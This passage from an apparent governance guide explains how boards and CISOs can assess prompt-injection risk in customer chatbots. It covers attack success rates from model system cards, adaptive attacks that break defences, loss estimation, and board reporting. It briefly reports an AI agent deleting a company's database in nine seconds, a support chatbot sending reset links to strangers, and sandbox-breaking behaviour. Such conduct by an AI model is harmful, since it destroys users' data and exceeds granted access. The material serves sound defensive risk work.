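| Pay a refund | Up to £100 per order | Sometimes, if the customer returns the money | The payment software above £100, and the payments team at any time |
| Change a delivery address | Any order still in the warehouse | Yes, until the van leaves | Warehouse staff, who can hold the order |
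| Delete a customer account | The whole customer record | Only from a separate backup | A member of staff, who must approve each deletion |

The lookup tool's mistakes are the hardest to undo, although it seems the most harmless because it changes nothing. Meta could return an account to its owner, but it couldn't take back what an intruder had read in the owner's messages. The main safeguard for a tool like this has to be a limit on what it can reach. Address changes are easy to reverse, so the shop can let the chatbot make them freely as long as someone notices errors before the van leaves.

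"Can it be undone?" also needs a more exact answer than "we have backups," because PocketOS had backups too. The director should ask whether the agent could delete them, either directly or with a password it might find, and when someone last restored the system from a backup. A useful answer would give the date of that test and how many hours of orders the shop would have lost.

Stopping an unsafe command depends as much on the time available as on who has the authority. Nobody at PocketOS could have intervened in nine seconds, so only a control that acted before the deletion would have helped. Meta could switch its tool off within a day, but the tool had been sending links to strangers for six weeks before anyone there acted, so Meta's problem was slow detection. A CISO who names the person with the off switch should also say how that person would know when to use it.

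## From test results to an estimate of loss

A director who knows what a chatbot can access will probably ask next how likely an attack is to succeed and what it would cost. Model providers publish test results that help answer the first question. To estimate the loss in money, the CISO also needs to know how often attackers try, what a successful attack would reach and what the damage would cost. Most of this information has to come from inside the company.

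### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their aim. If testers launch 1,000 attacks and 20 make the model follow the attacker's instructions, the rate is 2 percent. But if the testers spread those attacks over ten simulated tasks, with 100 tries at each, and got through at least once on eight of them, they could also correctly report that they succeeded on 80 percent of the tasks. A director who hears either figure should ask how many tries the attacker had at each task, and whether the attacker could change the attack after seeing it fail.

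Providers publish these rates in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how it performed in tests. Two useful recent ones are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later. Both give results on an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The benchmark replays about 1,800 attacks that people devised in Gray Swan's public competitions. Anthropic also reports tests with Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns by practising on the test targets against earlier Claude models.

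| Model and task | Tries per target | Could the attacker adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | 15 | No, fixed list | 1.0% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | 15 | No, fixed list | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| Claude Fable 5.1, controlling a screen | 200 | Yes | 0.07% of tries, 2 of 14 targets |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 200 | Yes | 9.26% of tries, 31 of 40 targets |
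| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Yes | 56.87% of tries, 38 of 40 targets |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | Yes | 2.68% of tries, 27 of 40 targets |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Yes | 90.93% of tries, all 40 targets |

The Claude rows leave out the filters that Anthropic builds to catch prompt injection. With those filters on, the stronger attacker's success rate fell to 12.80 percent against Fable 5.1 and 18.21 percent against Opus 5, but it still succeeded against 36 of the 40 targets for Fable 5.1 and all 40 for Opus 5.

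The two Opus 5 rows describe the same model and the same 40 targets. Only the attacker changed. Gray Swan trained the new version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers the newer test highly permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the system they mean to attack, and each extra try raises the chance that someone notices. These are good reasons not to read 91 percent as a forecast, but they don't make the earlier 2.68 percent trustworthy, since it depended on the attacker's skill as much as on the model's resistance.

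Attack success also depends on the chatbot's task. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attackers failed in all 200 tries against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a screen, a single try worked 17.8 percent of the time. Under the adaptive attacker, Fable 5.1 was instead more vulnerable when coding than when controlling a screen. The nearest match to a refund chatbot in the Gray Swan benchmark is tool use, where the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0 percent within 15 tries, but those attacks came from the fixed list.

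The attack success rate reported for one model can also mostly reflect another model's answers. When one of Anthropic's safety filters flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95 percent of the answers, and none of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The benchmark changes as well. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes rates within 15 tries of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which appear to come from an earlier version of the benchmark. By September the published figures were 4.8 and 27.0 percent. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report by then, which probably explains much of the rise. A board that sees a rate change between quarters should ask whether the test changed. The model may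 also have changed. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), so the September figures describe its predecessor.

### Why near-zero rates often don't last

The best evidence against relying on fixed lists comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences with methods tailored to each. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

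Two of the defences are designed to keep the model focused on the genuine request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. A standard list of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defences. An automated search that kept adjusting its attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, and people got past the defences in every scenario where the fixed attacks had all failed.

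The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They did not measure how much effort a real thief would spend, and they warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable between defences. So the furniture shop can't use the study to estimate how often its chatbot will fail. But the results do mean that a vendor's "99 percent blocked" is weak evidence about a determined attacker unless the vendor's testers were free to adapt their attacks. The jump in Opus 5's rate is a later example of this, from a provider's report on its own product.

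### What repeated tries do to a small rate

A low rate per try can still add up to a high chance of failure, because an attacker rarely has to stop at one try. Call the chance that a single try works *p*. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that *k* tries all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

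1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a chatbot blocks 99 percent of attacks, *p* is 1 percent. For an attacker who tries 200 times, the chance that every try fails is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent, so the chance of getting through at least once is about 87 percent. With *p* at 0.1 percent, the chance of getting through falls to about 18 percent.

A test with no successes doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail, the result is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent, because at that rate there is a 5 percent chance that all 300 would fail. This figure comes from solving (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 for *p*. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut known as the rule of three. At a rate of 1 percent, an attacker who tries 200 times has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

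In Anthropic's browser tests with Fable 5.1's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in ten tries at each of 110 targets. The rule of three, applied to all 1,100 tries, gives an upper limit of about 0.27 percent on the attack success rate. But ten tries at the same target may largely repeat one another. If they do, the test is closer to 110 tries, and the limit rises to 2.7 percent. Anthropic's testers developed these attacks against an older model, so neither limit covers someone who designs an attack for the current one.

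The developer Willison (2026) makes that last point about a public challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05 percent, but only for attackers like those who took part. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but advises against any production system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

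### Why real tries are not independent

The formula often overstates the success of repeated tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's attack success rates for a model from late 2025, which were 4.7 percent for one try, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. Starting from 4.7 percent, the formula predicts about 38 percent for ten tries, which is close, and 99 percent for a hundred, which is far too high.

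The main reason is that some targets are harder to break than others. Imagine ten chatbots, one of which falls to every attack and nine of which never do. The average success rate is 10 percent, so by the formula, 200 tries would almost certainly break any given chatbot. But nine of them would be unbroken after 200 tries, or 2,000. Something like this happened in Anthropic's first coding test. If every try against Fable 5.1 had had the same 9.26 percent chance of success, a target's chance of surviving 200 tries would have been less than one in 200 million, yet nine of the 40 targets survived.

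Other effects push the opposite way. An attacker who learns from each failure makes better attempts later, so a success rate measured on first attempts can understate the danger. Successful attacks also tend to come in clusters, because thousands of companies use the same few models, and an attack that works on one company's assistant may work on many others in the same week.

When a provider publishes the rate for ten or a hundred tries, the CISO should use that figure instead of calculating it from the single-try rate. The formula is still useful as a warning when only the single-try rate is available.

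### From a success rate to money

Even a well-measured attack success rate is not the chance of a breach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which count successful attempts in OpenAI's own test environments. An attempt succeeds in such a test if the model follows the attacker's instruction. In a real company, the result also depends on who chooses to attack and what the model can reach.

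FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is the best-known method for combining these pieces. It expresses risk as loss exposure, which combines how often a harmful event is likely to happen with how much it is likely to cost. An analyst works out the frequency from how often attackers try and what share of attempts succeed. The cost includes the company's direct losses, such as staff time and repairs, and losses from other people's reactions, such as fines, lawsuits and customers who leave.

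Every number in this example is invented. A retailer much larger than the furniture shop has an assistant that faces 200 serious attempts a year, meaning deliberate attacks by people with some skill. One percent of these attempts make the model do what the attacker wants. Of those, 30 percent reach customer records, and each such event costs the retailer $2 million.

The retailer should expect two successful attacks a year (200 × 1 percent), of which 0.6 on average reach customer records, for an average loss of $1.2 million a year. The chance that at least one attack reaches customer records in a year is 45 percent, from the same formula as before with *p* at 0.3 percent (1 percent × 30 percent).

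The retailer would never lose exactly the average of $1.2 million in a year. In about 55 years out of 100 it would lose nothing, in about 33 it would lose $2 million, and in about 12 it would lose $4 million or more. These odds assume that the tries are independent, but the average is the same whether successful attacks are spread out or bunched together. If one new technique lets several attackers in at once, the retailer will have more years with no loss and some with larger losses.

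The retailer can use the estimate to compare spending options. It could buy a better filter that halves the success rate of attacks. Or it could limit the assistant's access to the signed-in customer's record, so that only 3 percent of successful attacks reach anything that matters.

| | Events a year | Average yearly loss | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as built | 0.6 | $1.2 million | 45% |
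| Success rate halved to 0.5% | 0.3 | $600,000 | 26% |
| Reach cut from 30% to 3% | 0.06 | $120,000 | 6% |

On its own, cutting the chatbot's reach saves $1.08 million a year, and the filter saves $600,000. If the retailer cuts the reach first, however, the filter saves only another $60,000, so a filter that costs $200,000 a year is no longer worth buying. A CISO who presents the two as separate savings would promise the board more than the retailer loses now.

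If the 1 percent is a rate per try, 200 has to be the number of tries. If it is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries, 200 has to be the number of attackers who will persist that long. Mixing the two up can change the estimate more than tenfold.

### Why a range is better than a single figure

Nobody at the retailer knows that there will be 200 serious attempts, so suppose its staff instead give ranges that they are 90 percent sure of: between 50 and 500 attempts, a success rate of 0.2 to 3 percent, a reach of 10 to 50 percent, and a cost of $500,000 to $5 million for each event.

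Multiplying the four low ends gives a yearly average of $5,000, and multiplying the four high ends gives $37.5 million. Neither is likely, because all four values would have to be at the same end of their ranges. FAIR analysts usually run a simulation that picks a value from each range, multiplies the four and repeats this thousands of times. If each value is as likely to be double the middle of its range as half of it (a lognormal distribution), 90% of the results fall between about $45,000 and $4.2 million. Half are below about $430,000, and the mean is about $1.1 million.

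The single figure of $1.2 million was close to the mean, but it did not show that the true average could easily be a third of that or might be more than three times as much. A range also lets the board apply its stated risk appetite. If the directors have agreed to bear an average loss of no more than $2 million a year, the CISO can tell them there is about a 13 percent chance that this assistant exceeds that limit.

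The ranges show where better information would help most. The success rate is the least certain input here, with a highest estimate 15 times its lowest, so the retailer would learn more from testing attacks on its own assistant than from refining its estimate of legal fees.

### What breach-cost data can and cannot supply

Outside data is easiest to find for one input, the cost of a single event. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), which IBM sponsors and the Ponemon Institute researches, puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12 percent more than the year before. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the sample as 602 breached organisations in 17 industries, studied through interviews. IBM sells security products, so it has an interest in large numbers.

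Every organisation in the study's sample had suffered a breach, so the study can't be used to estimate how often breaches happen, but it can help check the estimated size of a loss. If the invented retailer's CISO puts an event at $2 million, less than half of IBM's average, a director can fairly ask why. The CISO might answer with a breakdown: $500,000 for investigators and lawyers, $300,000 for notifying customers and answering their calls, and $1.2 million in lost sales. The director can question each of those figures, which is harder to do with a worldwide average.

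Two figures from IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* often appear in presentations about AI. The report found that 97 percent of organisations that had an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls on AI. It also found that heavy use of "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without the company's approval, added $670,000 to the average cost of a breach.

The 97 percent covers only companies that had suffered an AI-related breach. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* notes that these were 13 percent of the 600 companies, or about 78. IBM doesn't give the matching share for companies that had no such breach. If most of those lacked the same controls, the finding would show little about how much the controls help. The controls may well be worth having, but the case for them rests on incidents like PocketOS, where the agent's access determined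 the size of the loss.

The $670,000 is how much more a breach costs, on average, at companies with a lot of shadow AI. Those companies may be careless in other ways that also make breaches expensive. The figure also concerns staff pasting company data into unapproved tools, so a CISO shouldn't add it to an estimate for an approved customer chatbot.

Callahan, in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, gives the 2026 counterparts. Among organisations with AI breaches, 92 percent lacked access controls, and shadow AI figured in 43 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent. The new edition also rests on more AI cases. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20 percent of organisations, or at least 120 of the 602, had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. IBM's release also gives an average cost of $6 million for "AI-enabled" breaches, but those are mostly attacks in which criminals used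 AI, for example to impersonate someone with a deepfake, so the figure can't be used to estimate the loss when an attacker fools the company's own chatbot.

Insurers' claims records can fill a gap in IBM's study by showing how often losses happen. An insurer knows how many policies it has sold and how many led to a claim, so it can estimate how often companies of a given size and sector suffer a loss. It has also checked the bills before paying them. But claims cover only insured companies and only the losses that a policy pays for, so they leave out customers who take their business elsewhere. A company's broker may be able to supply figures for similar firms. Those figures will mostly describe ransomware and payment fraud, because chatbots are too new to have produced many claims and some policies may exclude AI losses.

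### The case against putting a number on it

Some security professionals think estimating loss this way does more harm than good. Their simplest objection is that the inputs are guesses, and multiplying four guesses gives a result that looks like a measurement. Once $1.2 million is on a slide, people forget that it came from guesses.

They can also argue that attackers don't behave like fires or floods. An insurer can use last year's fires to estimate next year's because fires don't adapt to defenses, as attackers do. Against Opus 5, a better attacker raised the success rate about 34-fold while the model stayed the same. The same increase would raise the invented retailer's average loss from $1.2 million to about $41 million a year, even if the retailer changed nothing.

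An average yearly loss also doesn't show the risk of ruin. A large retailer would survive losing $1.2 million every year, but a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing $120 million has the same average and might close the business.

The objection that the estimate is guesswork is the easiest to answer, because a company that launches a chatbot has already judged the likely loss to be acceptable. Nobody can challenge that judgement unless it is written down. If the estimate is a range with its assumptions listed, the head of customer service can dispute them, for example by arguing that 200 attempts is too low for a shop that has just been in the news.

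The objection about changing attackers is stronger. A CISO can't know today how good next year's attackers will be, and an estimate built on today's success rate will go out of date. The comparison between controls is less affected, because cutting the reach from 30 percent to 3 percent divides the loss by ten whether the success rate is 1 percent or 34 percent. The $41 million is also unrealistic in assuming that the retailer would leave the assistant running through some 20 breaches. A retailer that noticed the first one would switch it off, so the estimate should include how quickly the retailer would notice.

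However accurate its estimates, a company can't average out a loss that it would not survive, so the sensible response is a fixed limit, whatever the expected cost. Willison's advice about irreversible damage applies here, as does David C's suggestion that an LLM may not suit some jobs. If losing the whole customer database would put the retailer out of business, its assistant should have no means of exporting that database, even if the expected loss is only a few thousand dollars a year.

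## What the CISO reports to the board

Directors see very little of the work behind a loss estimate. They get a few pages before each meeting and perhaps half an hour with the CISO, and between meetings they know only what management chooses to tell them. The CISO has to use those pages and that half hour to cover chatbot risk along with every other cyber risk the company faces.

### The routine in NACD's handbook

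NACD's handbook for directors includes a model reporting routine by Gregory Touhill, who directs the CERT Division, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Report | When | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-risk brief | Every board meeting | Two-page memo and a dashboard | Trends and resources needed |
| Deep-dive session | Every quarter | 30-minute workshop | Strategy, emerging threats and budget |
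| Material-incident update | Within 24 hours of finding that an incident is material | One-page sheet and a follow-up call | Facts, impact, containment and disclosure |

An incident is material if it matters enough to a reasonable investor that a listed company must disclose it. The 24 hours start when the company finds that an incident is material, which may be long after someone first noticed it.

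Touhill would have the regular brief show the company's five biggest cyber risks by likelihood and damage, the main metrics and how they have changed since last quarter, and every incident of medium severity or worse. It would also cover compliance, audit findings, spending plans, a comparison with peers, and new threats. In two pages and a dashboard, a customer chatbot will get a paragraph or a couple of lines, so the CISO needs to decide in advance what those lines must always contain.

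### The missing measures

Touhill also wrote the handbook's list of questions about AI for directors. Directors can use it to ask whether the company's AI systems are hardened against attacks such as prompt injection, how the company tests, certifies and monitors them, and how it makes sure that agents can reach only the data they are authorised to use. But the sample metrics table in the reporting routine has no measure that would answer these questions for a chatbot.

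The table covers ordinary security measures, such as the share of critical systems that require a second proof of identity at login (target above 98 percent), critical software flaws still open after 30 days (below 5 percent) and staff who click on test phishing emails (below 2 percent). A retailer could meet every target, with fully patched software and a current audit report from its vendor, while its assistant showed strangers other people's orders. The table's average time to detect an incident might help, but only if someone is watching what the assistant does.

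Touhill offers the table as a set of examples, and a company can add its own. The five measures below are the author's proposal, not NACD's. The figures are for the invented retailer whose yearly loss averages about $1.2 million.

| Measure | Retailer's figure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and agents with a named business owner | 9 of 11 | Any that nobody has told the security team about |
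| Chatbot tools whose limits are enforced by software outside the model | 12 of 15 | How much harm the other three could do, and whether the 12 limits are sensible |
| Attacks that succeed in the company's own tests | 3 of 300 tries, with testers free to adapt | How skilled the testers were |
| Time to notice a harmful action planted in a drill | 6 days | Any kind of harm that nobody thought to plant |
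| Estimated yearly loss against the board's limit | $45,000 to $4.2 million, against a limit of $2 million | The guesses behind the range, and a rare loss that would close the business |

Most of the figures are counts because directors can read a percentage as an exam mark. They may accept "80 percent of tools have enforced limits" without question, but they are more likely to ask about the other three if the report says "12 of 15". In this example, one of those three tools looks up customers' orders.

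The attack figure is the easiest to misread because it rises when the testers improve. The retailer should repeat last quarter's attacks alongside the new ones, so the board can tell whether the assistant got weaker or the testers got better. A board that treats every rise as a failure will encourage the CISO to order easier tests.

The drill may need the most explaining. Someone gets the assistant to do a harmless version of something forbidden, such as paying a refund to a dummy account, and the company measures how long anyone takes to notice. Meta's support chatbot sent reset links to strangers for six weeks, and a count of known incidents would have been zero for nearly all that time.

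A CISO who proposes these measures is also proposing how the board should judge the CISO. Directors can reduce this conflict of interest by agreeing on the measures before they see any results, keeping them the same from quarter to quarter, and having internal audit check one or two of the figures each year.

### How briefings go in practice

In a June 2026 survey of 132 public company directors, 65 percent listed AI among their boards' top issues for the coming quarter, up from 27 percent in early 2025 (Sikora, 2026, *NACD Quarterly Survey*). Cybersecurity threats came third, at 43 percent.

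Most CISOs brief their boards regularly but get little time. IANS Research, which advises security leaders, published a benchmark in March 2026 with the recruiter Artico Search and the advisory firm The CAP Group. According to IANS's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026), 95 percent of CISOs brief their boards regularly, for about 30 minutes. For 35 percent of boards, the briefing goes only to a committee. SecurityBrief US's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026) reports that only 10 percent of CISOs influence financial decisions. The figures on access come from a 2025 survey of 663 CISOs in North America.

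The same benchmark's figures on directors' views are much weaker because they come from 17 directors surveyed in December 2025. Of these, 14 (82 percent) rated reporting on regulatory trends satisfactory or excellent, and eight (47 percent) said the same of reporting on the impact of evolving threats. Even if the 17 were a random sample, the true share satisfied with reporting on evolving threats could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than two-thirds. IANS's *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade* (2026) reports that eight directors (47 percent) wanted better reporting on AI and emerging technology.

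The pattern is still believable because new regulations come with texts and deadlines that a CISO can summarise, whereas the timing of attacks isn't known in advance. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) also found that directors want risk reports to include more about emerging trends.

Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* reports a survey of 650 CISOs in nine countries, which Oxford Economics conducted in July and August 2025 for Splunk, a seller of security and monitoring software. In the survey, 85 percent named low cybersecurity fluency among non-technical executives as an obstacle to working with them, and 71 percent named disagreement over how much risk to accept. The question was about fellow executives, not directors, and CISOs may not be the best judges of why others don't understand them. In the same survey, 41 percent said they could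 not connect the return on security spending to reductions in risk.

Splunk also found that 73 percent of the CISOs it surveyed said their leaders expected them to fix vulnerabilities unrealistically fast. Prompt injection will make this worse because it has no complete fix. When a director asks when the company will patch it, the CISO should say that no patch will ever fix it completely, then explain what limits the damage.

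### What researchers heard from directors and CISOs

The best evidence on these conversations comes from *Inexpert Supervision* (Lowry, Vance and Vance, 2026), a peer-reviewed study based on interviews with 20 directors and 18 security executives and consultants who support boards. Directors without security expertise took the subject seriously and believed they were overseeing it well. But most of the experts thought these directors' questions were superficial ("How are we doing?") or prompted by the latest breach in the news ("Could that happen to us?").

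Eight of the 13 non-expert directors said expertise made no substantial difference to the questions directors ask, but all five expert directors and 12 of 13 executives and consultants said it did. Experts have an obvious interest in saying that expertise matters, and the study did not measure whether boards with experts suffer fewer breaches. One non-expert said that boards are "in the judgment business", and several worried that the rest of the board would rely too heavily on a lone specialist.

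Some non-expert directors rely on lists of questions from professional groups, and one expert director told the researchers that these colleagues don't fully understand what they are asking. They struggle with the second question, which has to respond to the CISO's answer. One CISO gave the board the list of questions it should ask. Lowry and colleagues call this circular governance, because the person being overseen sets the terms of the oversight.

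Any scheme that relies on directors asking the right questions about chatbots, including the handbook's, has a serious weakness. If a director asks whether the company has hardened its AI systems and the CISO says yes, the director learns almost nothing unless they know enough to follow up. A fixed set of figures helps a little, because a director can ask why "12 of 15" has not changed in a year without knowing how prompt injection works.

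Directors can also bring in someone who knows more. One expert director in the study, new to a company's security programme, suggested an independent review. When other directors asked what the worry was, the director said, in effect, that they couldn't know without looking. The company's CISO later said the review would not have happened without that push, and credited it with forcing the team to measure its weaknesses.

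### How a briefing can mislead

Jargon is the best-known fault. An expert director described CISOs and directors as speaking different languages, in "a dialogue of the deaf". A CISO might report that "ASR on indirect injection fell to 1 percent after classifier tuning", when the director needs to hear that testers tried 300 times to trick the assistant with text hidden in documents and succeeded three times. Removing technical terms isn't enough, because a plainly worded statement such as "We take a layered approach to AI security" can still tell the board nothing. The same expert director complained that briefings tended to be either too technical or too abstract for a board to use.

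Alarm gets a board's attention quickly, and some CISOs use it deliberately. CISOs interviewed for *'Cyber security is a dark art'* (2022) described drawing on fear and on incidents at other organisations. One said that fear comes with the question "so what are you doing about it", which the CISO can then answer. But some people interviewed by Lowry and colleagues said that directors' interest rises after an incident and then wanes, so a budget won through fear may not last as long as the problem. A CISO can still tell the board about PocketOS, the company whose agent deleted its database in nine seconds, but should add whether any agent in their own company could do the same. If none could, one sentence about PocketOS is enough.

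False assurance is harder to spot because it sounds like good news. "We have guardrails" is usually true, but the board needs to know what happens when they fail. A better answer for the retailer would be: "Our filters miss some attacks. When they do, the payment software still blocks any refund over its limit, but nothing yet stops the assistant from opening another customer's order."

NACD's handbook suggests that directors ask what backups the company has against ransomware and whether it has tested them, but the sample response lists backups, failover systems and continuity plans without mentioning testing. A better sample answer to a similar question elsewhere in the handbook mentions quarterly restoration tests. Compliance certificates can also give a board false comfort. Cambridge Judge Business School's *growing CISO role poses risks for companies* (2026), which summarises interviews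 with CISOs, directors and regulators, warns that companies confuse compliance with resilience and so end up with misleading measures of success. For stronger evidence, NACD recommends regular third-party tests and recovery simulations, with results reported in terms of business impact.

The count of blocked attacks is the least useful number on most dashboards. Suppose the retailer's filters blocked 40,000 attacks last quarter. If the filters catch 99 percent of attacks, about 400 got through. If they catch 90 percent, about 4,400 did. The board sees the same 40,000 either way. The number also goes up when more attackers try, when the vendor changes what it counts as an attack, or when the filter starts blocking innocent customers. A falling incident count can mislead too, because recorded incidents also fall when nobody is looking for them. Even so, the CISOs in Splunk's survey ranked incident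 reduction first among ways to show the return on security spending.

An executive above the CISO may change the report before the board sees it. In many companies the CISO works for the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's technology and may have championed the chatbot. One CISO told Lowry and colleagues that a former CIO's standing direction was to "paint your performance in the best possible light", and that the next CIO refused to show the board the figures that made security spending look inefficient.

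The researchers asked 33 more CISOs what percentage of CISOs filter board reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. The median answer was 40 percent. These answers are impressions of what other people do rather than a measured rate, but only one of the 33 answered zero.

A non-expert director in the study questioned whether CISOs hide bad news, pointing out that a bad audit finding can help a CISO win money for improvements. CISOs can have reason to report some bad news and hide other bad news, because threats from attackers support a bigger budget, while failures in the company's own controls reflect on the people who run them. A board should therefore be readier to doubt good news about controls than bad news about threats. Some CISOs may also avoid putting warnings in writing because they fear someone will later use the warnings against them.

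NACD suggests asking what is not being reported, and whether the CISO reports to the board directly or through a CIO or other senior leader. A committee could also meet the CISO alone for ten minutes and ask whether anyone wanted a figure removed or softened. A fixed list of measures helps because the board can see when an executive has dropped an embarrassing one.

### A one-page sheet for a leaked prompt

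NACD's incident sheet is meant for material incidents, and a leaked system prompt will seldom be one. The format suits smaller incidents too. Suppose that the invented retailer's assistant has revealed its instructions, and that its CISO sends this to the audit committee:

| | Customer assistant: instructions published online |
|---|---|
| **Status** | Tuesday, 5 p.m. Next update: Thursday noon. |
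| **What happened** | On Monday someone got our customer assistant to display its hidden instructions and posted them on a public forum. The post matches our own copy. |
| **What was reachable** | The instructions contain no customer data or passwords. They tell the assistant to show customers only their own orders, and nothing else enforces that rule. Someone who tricked the assistant could have read other customers' names, addresses and orders, but not card numbers. We switched order lookup off at 11 a.m. today. |
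| **Loss range** | If nobody misused the tool: about $30,000 in staff time, plus $40,000 for each week that order lookup stays off. If somebody did: $500,000 to $5 million. |
| **What we don't know** | Whether anyone read other customers' orders before 11 a.m. today. Our records go back 30 days and we have checked seven, with no sign of misuse so far. The general counsel is assessing whether we must notify anyone. |
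| **Decision sought** | The repair will take four weeks. The head of customer service wants order lookup back on this Friday. Until the repair is finished, that would put our expected losses at a rate of $2.5 million to $5 million a year, above the board's limit of $2 million, so it needs your approval. I recommend waiting. Please decide by Thursday evening. |

The CISO puts the time on the sheet and promises another update because some of the information will turn out to be wrong. NACD's handbook warns that what a company knows often changes during an incident. A director who reads the sheet a day later should be able to tell how old it is.

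The row on what was reachable covers more than the leaked text. The leak itself exposed little, but a CISO who reported only that would have misled the board. The more important fact is that the written rule was the only protection for customers' orders. The CISO has to admit this, even though the same weakness may have been one of the three missing from "12 of 15" for several quarters.

The loss row lists two cases without averaging them, because on the second day the CISO has no good basis for estimating the odds of misuse, and an average would describe neither case. The $500,000 to $5 million range is the retailer's existing estimate for any event in which a stranger reads customer records.

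The yearly rate in the last row is based on the retailer's earlier loss estimate, which assumed about four serious attempts a week. The CISO guesses that the publicity will raise that to eight to 16 a week, or roughly 400 to 800 a year. With the rest of the estimate unchanged, the estimated loss is $2.5 million to $5 million. The guess about publicity is the least certain part, and the CISO should say so if a director asks.

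The head of customer service has a fair case for turning on order lookup, because doing so may cost only slightly more on average than keeping it off. Over the four weeks, keeping it off would cost $160,000, and turning it on would cost between $190,000 and $380,000 on average. But that average combines a large chance of losing nothing with a 9 to 17 percent chance of losing about $2 million. The head of customer service could accept that risk alone if it were below the board's limit. It is above the limit, so the sheet goes to the directors for a decision.

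The row on what the CISO doesn't know shows how many of the 30 days of records have been checked. "We have found no evidence of misuse" would be true after checking one day or all 30, so a director can't tell from it how much doubt remains. If the CISO reports that seven days have been checked, the director can see that 23 have not.

NACD's list of contents for an incident briefing covers the event, the response, communication and notifications, recovery and business impact, and lessons learned. The author added the rows for what remains unknown and for a decision, which the list omits. Lessons learned can wait for a later report, because the second day is too early to know them.

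### When the board should hear

NACD advises boards and management to agree in advance on what triggers a special update, such as a level of financial loss, customer exposure or disruption. It also suggests asking what should prompt the CISO to contact the board directly. It leaves the figures to each company. The thresholds below are also the author's proposal, sized for the invented retailer.

| What has happened | Who hears | How soon |
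|---|---|---|
| Someone tricks a chatbot, but software outside the model prevents any harm | The board, as a count in the regular memo | Next meeting |
| A chatbot does harm that the company can undo, costing less than $100,000 and affecting fewer than 100 customers | The chief executive and the business owner, then the board in the regular memo | Same day, then next meeting |
| The harm passes either figure, a stranger may have read customer records, or a chatbot has destroyed data that the company can't restore | The audit committee's chair, by phone from the CISO | Within 24 hours of the first suspicion |
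| Management wants to run a chatbot above the board's loss limit | The audit committee, with a one-page sheet | Before it happens |
| The company finds that an incident is material | The whole board, with a one-page sheet and a call | Within 24 hours of the finding |

The third row counts time from the first suspicion because deciding whether an incident is material can take a while, and the people deciding may delay. The leaked prompt belongs in that row as soon as the CISO realises that only the prompt protects customers' orders, even if the retailer hasn't finished checking all 30 days of records.

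The table counts customers as well as money because a chatbot repeats its mistakes. A single wrongful $20 refund is trivial, but the same fault in a thousand conversations means something is broken. If Meta had judged its faulty reset links one account at a time, each case would have looked like a routine support problem.

The CISO should make urgent calls to the committee's chair without asking permission first, and tell the chief executive at the same time. Otherwise an executive who might filter a quarterly report could also delay the call. Some chief executives will dislike this arrangement, so they and the CISO should have that argument before an incident.

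Many companies lack the loss limit that the fourth row depends on. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of organisations had not formally defined their cyber risk appetite, though it had only 42 respondents and was not presented as representative. Companies without a limit can still use the other rows while their boards work one out. The figures will differ between companies, and perhaps the routes will too. In *A Contingency View of CISO–Board Interactions in Information Security Governance*, Nodehi, Huygh and colleagues (2025) held a workshop with CISOs and found that their ways of dealing with boards depend on the company and sometimes contradict one another.

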